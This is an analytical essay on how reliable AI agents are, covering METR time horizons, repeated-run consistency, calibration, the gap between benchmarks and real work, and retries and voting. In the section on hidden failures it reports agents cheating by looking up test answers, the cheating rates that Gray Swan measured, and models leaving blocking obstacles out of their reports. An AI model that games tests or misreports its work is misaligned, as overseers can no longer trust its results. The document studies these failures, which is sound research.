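| GPT-5.3-Codex | 7 h 45 min | 0.69 | 37 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 4 min | 0.61 | 20 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 h 9 min | 0.67 | 63 seconds |

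The other three models range from 31 seconds to a little over two minutes. Taken literally, these numbers mean that the 50% horizon grew tenfold while the 99% horizon didn't grow at all. This is the best evidence in METR's data for a ceiling, and it conflicts with METR's expectation that the two horizons would follow similar trends.

There are good reasons not to take it literally. The slopes depend heavily on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's slope is 1.11 on the older task set and 0.79 on the newer one. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same set. Zhao gives no margins of error for the slopes, and at 99% a small change in slope has a large effect.

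Nguyen and Fithian also confirmed METR's finding that one shared slope predicts unseen results better than separate slopes, on 11 of their 12 measures. With the shared slope, Claude Opus 4.6's 99% horizon is about two minutes instead of 20 seconds. However, using a shared slope means assuming that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast, so it can't show that the 99% horizon is growing.

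The apparent flattening depends on a small number of failures on easy tasks. METR (2026) got a steeper curve for Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a pass. That curve implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, roughly twelve times the original figure. Steady flattening is therefore less likely than it looks, but the failures on easy tasks still need an explanation. The longer tasks in METR's November update can't explain these failures because they test the other end of the curve.

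### Failures on the easiest tasks

One of METR's alternative curves had an error floor of 0.5%. With that floor, a 99% horizon exists, but 99.9% success is impossible even on the shortest tasks. If the floor were 1% or more, the 99% horizon would be zero, however long the 50% horizon became.

METR's data don't show whether such a floor exists. The curve with a floor predicted unseen results about as well as the curve without one. Some failures on easy tasks could also come from faulty tasks or scoring, since a 1% fault rate in the test looks the same as a 1% floor on the agent's failure rate.

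*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a capable model can fail at problems a person would find trivial. It defines a *zero-error horizon* as the largest problem size up to which a model gets every problem right. GPT-5.2 made mistakes on very small problems in tests that included multiplying two numbers, deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, and checking whether brackets match.

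A low zero-error horizon doesn't imply a low success rate. There are 2,046 strings of zeros and ones up to ten digits long. A model that got just one wrong would have a 99.95% success rate, but its zero-error horizon would be below ten. The multiplication test also required the model to reply with only the answer, whereas an agent with a code editor could write a short program to multiply the numbers.

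The finished work may have a lower error rate than the floor for a single attempt. If errors are random, a second attempt or a check can catch most of them. But if an agent makes the same mistake every time, retrying doesn't help, and developers have to find the mistake and train the model out of it. On METR's tasks, an agent's runs usually all succeed or all fail, which suggests that many of its failures are repeated mistakes. Nobody has shown whether the same is true of the rare failures on easy tasks.

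Nobody has tracked how fast these failures are becoming rarer, either. A 1% floor would have to fall tenfold to allow 99.9% success, and that would take more than twenty years only if the floor took more than six years to halve. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the share of unusable AI output halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If failures on easy tasks became rarer at the same rate, a 1% floor would fall to 0.1% in seven to nine years.

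## Whether agents are becoming consistent and predictable as well as capable

Some leading models of 2026 repeat their successes far more often than their predecessors did. Agents have improved less at recognising which tasks they will fail, and some still hide failures or leave them out of their reports.

An accounts manager who knows that an agent has a 90% success rate can work out how many invoices it will get wrong, but not whether it will get the same ones wrong next month, whether it can identify them, or whether anyone will notice. A clerk's workload depends on all of these.

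### Best and worst cases over repeated runs

To measure consistency, testers run an agent several times on each task. The metric *pass@k* is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in k tries, and *pass^k* is the share on which it succeeds every time. With a single try, both equal the ordinary success rate, or pass@1.

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every invoice, and each try is independent. Over eight tries:

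*pass@8 = 1 − 0.1^8 = 99.999999%*

*pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 43%*

Suppose another agent always gets the same 90 of 100 invoices right and the other ten wrong. Its average is also 90%, but so are its pass@8 and pass^8. As with the foreign-currency invoices earlier, the manager can have the clerk handle the kinds of invoice the agent gets wrong.

The difference between pass@k and pass^k is the share of tasks on which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. A high pass@k is useful when an automatic check can pick out the successful attempt. pass^k is the better measure when the agent gets one attempt and nobody checks it.

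Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, want testers to report results over all k tries, because average accuracy measures only capability. They would also count a system as behaving reliably when it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the task to a person. A plain pass^k score gives no credit for this, so an agent that flags an unclear bill scores the same as one that pays it wrongly.

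### What the Princeton study measured

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* is the most detailed attempt to measure consistency, predictability and capability separately. Rabanser and colleagues tested 14 models for the February 2026 version and 15 for the final one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released these models between early 2024 and mid-2026. The team developed twelve measures for four dimensions of reliability taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

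| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much of its success rate the agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination (whether the agent is more confident on tasks it gets right), and a score that combines the two |
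| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

The researchers tested agents on GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions for a general assistant that involve browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change their bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of the instructions, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

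The moderate reliability gains mentioned earlier were on τ-bench's structured tasks, while reliability barely improved on GAIA's open-ended tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models in the final version, were noticeably more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

Most agents handled broken tools well. Rewording the prompt caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that interprets a question slightly differently may start a very different web search.

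Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs differ more. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. For example, an invoice agent might look for duplicates before paying on some runs and after paying on others. Both orders may lead to the same result if the agent finishes, but if it pays first and is then interrupted, a duplicate payment may go unnoticed.

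### How much of the lag comes from the scale

The slow rise in reliability results partly from how the team scored it. On the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, success rates range from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Weak agents can score well because failing every time counts as consistent. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for getting the same outcome on repeated runs, close to the most accurate agent's 0.85. Because the lowest overall reliability score is already 0.69 on a scale that ends at 1, reliability has much less room to rise than accuracy.

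Comparing how far each agent falls short of a perfect score is fairer. The agent with the highest overall reliability fails about a third as often as the agent with the lowest, and its reliability score falls short of perfect by a little over two-fifths as much. By this measure, reliability still lags slightly behind capability.

The consistency scores published in February were also too low. A mistake in the formula gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so four successes out of five counted the same as an even split. The corrected score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Four successes out of five now score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Rabanser and colleagues originally reported outcome consistency scores from 0.30 to 0.75. Scores on the corrected leaderboard, which includes newer models, range from 0.55 to 0.87. The team found that the general trend still held.

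The researchers acknowledge that their two tests cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each test with a single *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold could give quite different results. They used 26 tasks from τ-bench, so each task is worth almost four percentage points. Where possible, they turned off the randomness in how models choose words, so agents in normal use may be less consistent than the scores suggest. However, they chose their measures before running the experiments, so they couldn't pick the ones that best fitted their hypothesis.

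### Newer models on repeated runs

Tests of more recent models give more encouraging results on consistency. In the largest, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), each model made 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks that involve changing a company's records. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate, at 58%, but it succeeded on all 20 runs for 47% of the tasks, second only to Claude Opus 5, which was just ahead. About four-fifths of GPT-6 Astra's successes came from tasks it never failed. A model with an independent 58% chance of success on every run would pass all 20 on about one task in 50,000.

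Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 87% of the tasks at least once but passed all 20 runs on only 22%. The share of tasks that OpenAI's model passed in all 20 runs more than doubled in one generation. Kimi-K3 solved the most tasks at least once, 94%, but solved only 18% every time.

The same difference between strong and weak models appears in other kinds of work. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had agents find the causes of faults in computer systems, with three runs per case. Replacing the model Luna with a stronger one, Sol, mostly made agents succeed regularly on cases they had solved only occasionally. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only two to seven percentage points, while the share solved on some runs but not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%.

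*CausalDS* (2026) reports a similar pattern in data analysis. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra's results barely changed over ten attempts. Within five attempts, two weaker models, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, came close to Astra in the share of tasks they solved at least once (pass@k), but the share they solved on every attempt (pass^k) fell. A company that saw only the best of five attempts could easily think the three models were about equally good.

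These results don't necessarily contradict the finding about size, because stronger models aren't always larger, and developers may have trained the newer ones for consistency. The improvement isn't universal, though. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a test of 17 engineering programs, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding on all three.

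Measurements of consistency can also vary widely. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran Anthropic's Sonnet repeatedly on 87 tasks, and the model's result changed between runs on 25% of them. In a second round, on 50 of the same tasks with the same settings, the result changed on 46%. Small differences between models on a few dozen tasks therefore mean little. The jump from 22% to 47% is far better supported because it is based on about 10,000 runs per model.

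### Easy questions asked sixteen times

A model can be consistent on hard tasks and still fail trivial ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. A model gets credit for a family only if it gives 16 correct answers, four for each question. The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try, but earned credit for only 86% of families on average.

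*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed best, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and completing 92.4% of families. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 80.5% of families and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 73.7%. The weakest model completed 18.6%, although it could solve almost every family at least some of the time.

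Astra completed 92.4% of families. If its errors had been spread randomly over all the questions, it would have completed only about 70% (0.978^16). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families that it gets wrong repeatedly, and a manager can plan around failures of that kind.

The test also exaggerates how often models fail at easy things, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models. If their errors were independent, they would complete only about 21% of families. People probably repeat the same mistakes and so would do better than that, but without a human score on the same measure, we can't say that the 92.4% is worse than human.

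Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, with misjudged positions and miscounted objects among the main problems. Longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. An invoice agent may therefore be more likely to misread a column on a scanned bill than to add it up wrongly, and reasoning longer about the sum won't correct the misreading. However, the models couldn't run code or search the web in this test, and an agent that could enlarge part of the image might do better.

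### Whether an agent knows when it will fail

An agent that fails unpredictably can still save a lot of checking if it flags the results most likely to be wrong. Good calibration isn't enough for this. An agent that gives 90% confidence for every invoice and gets 90% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but a clerk can't tell from those scores which invoices to check.

The clerk needs the agent's confidence to show *discrimination*. The discrimination score is the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen task it completed than about a randomly chosen task it failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

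Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but had stagnated on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on Princeton University's leaderboard scores 0.54 for discrimination, which ties for the lowest of the 15 agents, while the highest score is 0.75.

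Even a score of 0.75 isn't much help to the clerk. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 invoices right, and its confidence in right and wrong results follows bell curves of equal width. To catch nine of the ten errors, the clerk would have to check about 66 invoices, starting with those the agent was least confident about. With a score of 0.54, the number rises to about 88, compared with 90 if the clerk picked invoices at random.

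A second model that reads the full record of a run, or a program trained on past runs, might predict failures better than asking the agent how confident it is. Rabanser and colleagues didn't use these methods because they add cost or need a lot of labelled data, so their scores represent what an ordinary user can get now. Faulty tests can also make agents look worse than they are. When the team removed the τ-bench tasks with errors, calibration improved, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

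Google's Gemini 4 models already decline most of the AA-Omniscience questions they can't answer, so developers can train models to recognise when they don't know a fact. The related skill of recognising that a long piece of work has gone wrong is probably harder, because the error may be in a step that seemed fine at the time.

### Failures that nobody sees

The most damaging failures are those that look like successes. Princeton University researchers found some when they audited their own experiment. In many GAIA runs, the agent had gone straight to a website with a copy of the test's answers. It could also open a file containing the right answer to the question it was working on. The researchers closed both routes before the final version, but without the audit, looking up the answer would have counted as solving the problem.

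Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan, a security startup, published results from 25 test scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's two models differ by nearly 55 percentage points, which suggests that cheating depends heavily on the model and how its developer trained it, rather than being a fixed property of the technology.

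In accounts work, an agent that can't explain a difference might invent an adjustment to make the totals agree, and a clerk who checks only the totals would approve it. In the earlier example, where a payment error costs as much as 4,000 minutes of work, the work could go unchecked only if the error rate was below about 1 in 1,000. A cheating rate of 0.8% would be eight times that limit. Rates in safety tests may not carry over to ordinary bookkeeping, but the comparison shows that even a low rate of hidden failures can be too high for such work to go unchecked.

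An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. So the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests was worse than its predecessor at reporting some problems. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, greatly reduced the omissions, so this fault may be fairly easy to fix.

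### Is the gap shrinking?

The gap between capability and reliability is probably shrinking for the strongest models, but only because they are becoming more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that the gap was stable or growing, but their data predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the two most consistent models on the 507 business tasks. The main uncertainty is whether those gains extend to open-ended work, since the older models made the least progress on GAIA. The best way to find out would be to test the newer models on the same twelve measures.

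The gap between agents' accuracy and the ability to predict their failures looks stable on structured tasks and is growing on open-ended ones, where accuracy keeps rising but discrimination does not. Hidden failures show no clear trend yet, because Gray Swan's rates cover only one point in time and OpenAI's results improved in some cases and worsened in others.

Greater consistency can partly make up for an agent's poor judgment of when it is wrong. If an agent keeps failing on the same supplier's bills, the company can see this in its records, even if the agent is confident about every bill. This works best for routine work, because a company has no past results for a task it has never seen. The records can also go out of date. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about a system may no longer hold after a change to its model, instructions or tools, so a company that switches to a better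 model may have to learn again where the agent fails.

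## Whether test results carry over to real work

Agents do much worse at real work than their benchmark results suggest. This gap delays automation, but it suggests a lasting limit only if agents also improve much more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. The most detailed figures come from inside OpenAI, where agents' 50% horizon on real tasks seems to be growing only a little more slowly than on METR's tests. The growth of their 80% horizon is far less certain.

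### What benchmark tasks leave out

Understanding AI, a newsletter, points out that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. An invoice benchmark might give an agent a folder of bills and a ledger, then check its work against an answer key. A clerk doing the same job also has to work out what the manager meant by "sort out the March account", remember what the company agreed with a supplier last year, and perhaps ring the supplier about a charge. The clerk's note explaining a difference should also make sense to an auditor, which no script can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, opens by acknowledging that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance is unclear.

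Missing context alone can make a task take much longer. For the same paper, METR had outside contractors fix problems in its own code, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that rate, a ten-minute job for an insider would take a capable newcomer between 50 minutes and three hours, and an agent usually starts as a newcomer. A commenter on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* calls this a "context penalty" but grants that forecasters should arguably discount it. One reason is that a company can write down much of what its staff know and give it to the agent.

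The kind of work matters at least as much. METR noted in January 2026 that horizons were fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

It is hard to say in general which tasks suit agents. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that they do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for such patterns by having GPT-5.4 grade METR's tasks on various properties and comparing the grades with agents' results. The author came to think that simple, measurable properties don't describe agents' strengths well. But a computer can score nearly all of METR's tasks, so the comparison couldn't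 show much about work that a computer can't score.

### When a person judges the result

METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when a person judges the work as a whole. In an August 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. It passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them, but none of the 18 results was ready to *merge* (add to the project). Common problems were missing tests, poor formatting and code that would be hard to maintain. METR estimated that the results that passed would need another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced programmer would need for the whole task.

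METR later had software maintainers review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark popular at the time. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes. However, the agents couldn't revise their work after a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would, so some of the rejected changes may have needed only another round of revision.

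Both studies used models that are now old. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition released a newer test, *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades code changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in November. That is much higher than none out of 18, but the projects and grading differ too much for the two results to form a trend. The best model in the comparison still falls well short of what maintainers want, on a kind of work where agents are unusually strong.

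### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of how agents do on real assignments. The November edition of its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's researchers without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that this rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

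These numbers depend on an AI classifier that estimates how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded, according to the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain, and these are probably the ones where success is hardest to define. For example, if agents succeeded on 46% of 70 tasks with clear outcomes but only 20% of 30 uncertain ones, their overall success rate would be 38%.

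In the six months before the September edition, people intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Including these tasks therefore more than doubles the agents' success rate, but only unaided successes count towards automation.

Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for *inference* (running trained models). This is some support for the view that reliability limits on automation ease unevenly, even across technical work within one company.

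This variation makes the trend harder to interpret, because researchers changed what they delegated during the year. Suppose 30 of every 100 delegated tasks are training-run checks and 70 are complex inference coding. At the rates above, agents complete about 41 of them. If researchers notice where agents do well and delegate 60 checks and 40 coding tasks instead, agents complete about 57, even though no model has improved. The bias could also go the other way, since the September edition describes researchers delegating higher-level and longer tasks as the year went on. Grouping tasks by length removes some of that effect, but a three-hour task in October may still have been harder than a three-hour task in March.

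Researchers' behaviour is a second, cruder sign that the agents are useful. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 by October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. But OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, and heavy use could include many failed runs. Researchers still complained to interviewers about the agents' poor research judgment and "AI slop".

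### How Naam gets a gap of 33 times

Naam bases his case against the benchmark trends on OpenAI's data and similar data from Google. He starts with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many benchmarks. Models that have both an index score and a METR horizon can be used to estimate the horizon for any given score. Naam applies this conversion to newer models and divides the estimated horizon by the company's *internal horizon*, the length of real task on which its agents succeed 80% of the time.

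For the models that each company's researchers were using, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam also compares the internal horizons with the estimated horizon of the best model on 1 September, 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

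| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-based 80% horizon of the best model | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |
| Ratio to the internal horizon | 133 | 177 |
| Implied internal 80% horizon | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Ratio for the models in use | 33 | 41 |
| Implied benchmark-based horizon of those models | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |

The last row assumes that both of Naam's ratios for a company use the same internal figure.

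OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check on Naam's figure of 12 minutes. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the two-to-four-hour band is about 2.8 hours, and that of the next band is about 5.7 hours. The logistic curve that METR uses, drawn through 46% success at 2.8 hours and 35% at 5.7 hours, reaches 50% at 2 hours 13 minutes and 80% at 16 minutes. The published rates therefore imply a figure close to Naam's. But the 16 minutes is extrapolated from much longer tasks, with success rates far below 80%.

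Naam considers three objections to his comparison. One is that the Epoch index might be the wrong measure, since converting an index of general ability into a time horizon can introduce errors. The horizon can also be estimated from METR's own results, without the index. The best 80% horizon reached three hours in April, and if it then doubled every 3.6 months, it would have been between six and a half and eight hours by 1 September, close to the last row of the table. To reach 26.7 hours by then, it would have had to double about every six weeks, far faster than METR has measured. The ratios of 33 and 41 are therefore reasonably well supported without the index, while those of 133 and 177 look much too high.

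Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Its agents appear to contribute a great deal. The Rundown AI cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably mostly because of help from AI. However, a lead for Anthropic could explain only the larger ratios, which use the best model from any company. The factor of 33 compares OpenAI's models on benchmarks with OpenAI's models at work, so Anthropic's lead wouldn't affect it.

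The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Benchmark designers try to remove tasks that nobody could complete, but a researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to repair a system it has no permission to change. If a fifth of delegated tasks are impossible, even a perfect agent succeeds only 80% of the time. In that case, counting only the possible tasks raises the 80% horizon on the same curve from 16 minutes to 44, and shrinks a 33-fold gap to about 12-fold. Nobody has published the true share of impossible tasks. For training-run checks it can't be more than 21%, since agents succeeded on 79% of them.

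The context penalty could account for much of the rest of the gap. METR's task lengths are closer to a newcomer's times. If OpenAI's classifier estimates times for a researcher who knows the company's code, work that takes that researcher 12 minutes might take a newcomer one to three and a half hours. Together with impossible tasks, this could explain the whole gap, though both corrections are guesses. Even so, employers pay for insiders' hours, so if agents can reliably take over only the jobs that insiders finish in 12 minutes, they save little labour, however well they do on tasks timed on newcomers.

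### A shorter horizon or a slower one?

If agents' time horizons stay 33 times shorter on real work than on benchmarks, they are about five doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, agents would reach any given horizon on real work about a year and a half after reaching it on benchmarks. That delay matters to a company planning next year's budget, but the limit would still be temporary. The gap would be evidence of a permanent limit only if it kept widening.

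Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either extrapolations of METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. The March and October rates suggest the same at 80% success, but something very different at 50%. The horizons below come from the same rough calculation as before.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
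|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted success, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Unassisted success, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |
| 80% horizon if a fifth of tasks are impossible | 19 min | 44 min | 6 months |

The 50% horizon on real work doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months in METR's latest update. The 80% horizon hardly grew, because agents gained about as many percentage points on longer tasks as on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 had a similar slope, and a handful of failures on easy tasks explained much of its flattening.

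The 80% figures are too sensitive to small changes to support a claim about growth in either direction. If the March rate for two-to-four-hour tasks had been 24% instead of 23%, the 80% horizon would have been 16 minutes in both months and wouldn't have grown at all. The same change only lengthens the doubling time of the 50% horizon from five months to six. Impossible tasks affect the growth estimate even more than they affect the size of the gap. If they make up a fifth of the total in both months, the 80% horizon doubles every six months instead of every 19. Naam's stronger claim, that the gap is growing, therefore depends on the share of tasks that are impossible, which OpenAI could probably estimate by having researchers review a sample of the failures.

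An older result also suggests that real work differs from tests more in how well agents perform than in how fast they improve. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. Even the messier tasks were fairly tidy compared with ordinary office work, so this is only mild evidence about work with unclear goals.

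Even the slow estimate does not imply a ceiling. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes has to double between seven and eight times to reach a 40-hour working week. That takes about four years if it doubles every six months and about 12 years if it doubles every 19 months. The horizon would miss the twenty-year cutoff only if each doubling took more than two and a half years. The changing mix of tasks could mean that the true pace is slower than these estimates, but for the pace to be that slow, the changing mix would have to account for most of the measured progress since March.

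### Work whose outcome is hard to judge

All of these growth rates are for tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. Much professional work, including much research, has no clear outcome for months, if ever. METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgment in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

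The designs have improved, however. METR rated those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must be lower than actual usefulness, since none of the designs was actually useful. Two verbal ratings can't establish a rate of progress to compare with the doubling times for software. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

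METR itself still relies heavily on benchmarks. Its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 included Sunlight, a task in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report (METR, 2026). But METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it already knew about trends and earlier models.

Other attempts to judge research as a whole have also found agents well short of replacing researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that it can't, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research and development but isn't significantly accelerating the whole process, and people remain involved. A researcher who successfully delegates three-hour tasks still has to choose which ones are worth doing,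 and the success rate on those tasks doesn't measure the ability to make that choice.

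## What near-perfect reliability costs

A company that needs fewer errors can use a better model, run the agent several times and keep the best result, or have a person or program check the work. A better model helps on every kind of task, but repeated attempts help mainly when a program can check the answers. If only a person can check them, the checking soon costs far more than running the AI.

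### When trying again helps

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and a perfect check identifies any success. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.5^5, or about 3%, so allowing five attempts raises the success rate to about 97%.

Real agents get much less out of retrying, because they often fail the same tasks every time. In the METR results described earlier, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and varied on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the varying tasks, its average is also 50%, but extra attempts change the result only on those tasks:

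*success in five attempts = 1/3 + (1/3 × 97%) + 0 ≈ 66%*

A thousand attempts would raise this only to 67%. That figure may be slightly too low, because METR makes about six attempts per task, and an agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails all six more than half the time. GPT-5 may therefore be able to complete some of the tasks it "always" failed, given enough attempts.

Retrying also depends on the quality of the check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives formulas for an agent that keeps trying until a check accepts something. If s is the chance that the check accepts an attempt, and b is the chance that an attempt is wrong but the check accepts it anyway, then:

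*average number of attempts = 1/s*

*chance that the accepted result is wrong = b/s*

If a check accepts 95% of right results and 10% of wrong ones, an agent that is right half the time needs about two attempts on average to get a result accepted, and 10% of accepted results are wrong. An agent that is right a tenth of the time needs more than five attempts, and 49% of accepted results are wrong. If the agent can't do the task at all, every accepted result is wrong, and retrying makes it more likely that a wrong result will be accepted.

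*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this effect in programming. It checked code with automatic tests and penalized faulty code that passed them. The benefit of further attempts soon shrank and could turn negative, because the first few attempts solved the easy tasks and left the hard ones, where false passes were more likely. The models were weak by today's standards, but a stronger model would face the same problem on tasks at the edge of its ability.

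### Why majority votes often fail

Without a check, a company can run the agent several times and take the most common answer. Suppose the agent answers a yes-or-no question five times and its errors are independent. If it is right 80% of the time on that question, the majority answer will be right 94% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 32% of the time, because voting strengthens whichever answer is already more likely.

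*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting lowered the accuracy of small models on most problems in a set of hard science questions. It also found that two measures that take little compute, agreement among the first few answers and the model's uncertainty about each word, failed to predict when a vote would help.

A vote can also discard a right answer that a check would have found. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a model answered each mathematics problem in a set 10,000 times. On many problems it produced some right answers, but too few to win a vote.

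Voting does more damage when the models are checking work. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) asked models to judge the steps of mathematical solutions. On one kind of judgment about altered solutions, voting cut GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy from 76% to 32%, because the model consistently applied a wrong rule. Voting was more useful for a model that had been trained on the task and made only occasional mistakes.

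Using several models may not prevent errors, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

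Using models from different companies may not help either. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company. It also cites earlier research in which models made more similar errors as they became more capable. If that continues, voting will become less useful as errors become rarer.

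*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more positive. It found that agreement among a panel of independently trained models can pick out right answers better than a model trained to score each step of the reasoning, as long as the panel's errors aren't too similar. A company can test for this. Its accounts department, for example, could run three models on a few hundred old invoices whose correct treatment it knows, and see whether they misread the same ones.

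### What a checked task costs

The trade-off is easiest to see in money. Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it by hand, $5 when an agent does it, and $20 for a person to check. The check catches every error, and a person redoes every failed task. If p is the agent's success rate, the average cost is:

*5 + 20 + (1 − p) × 100*

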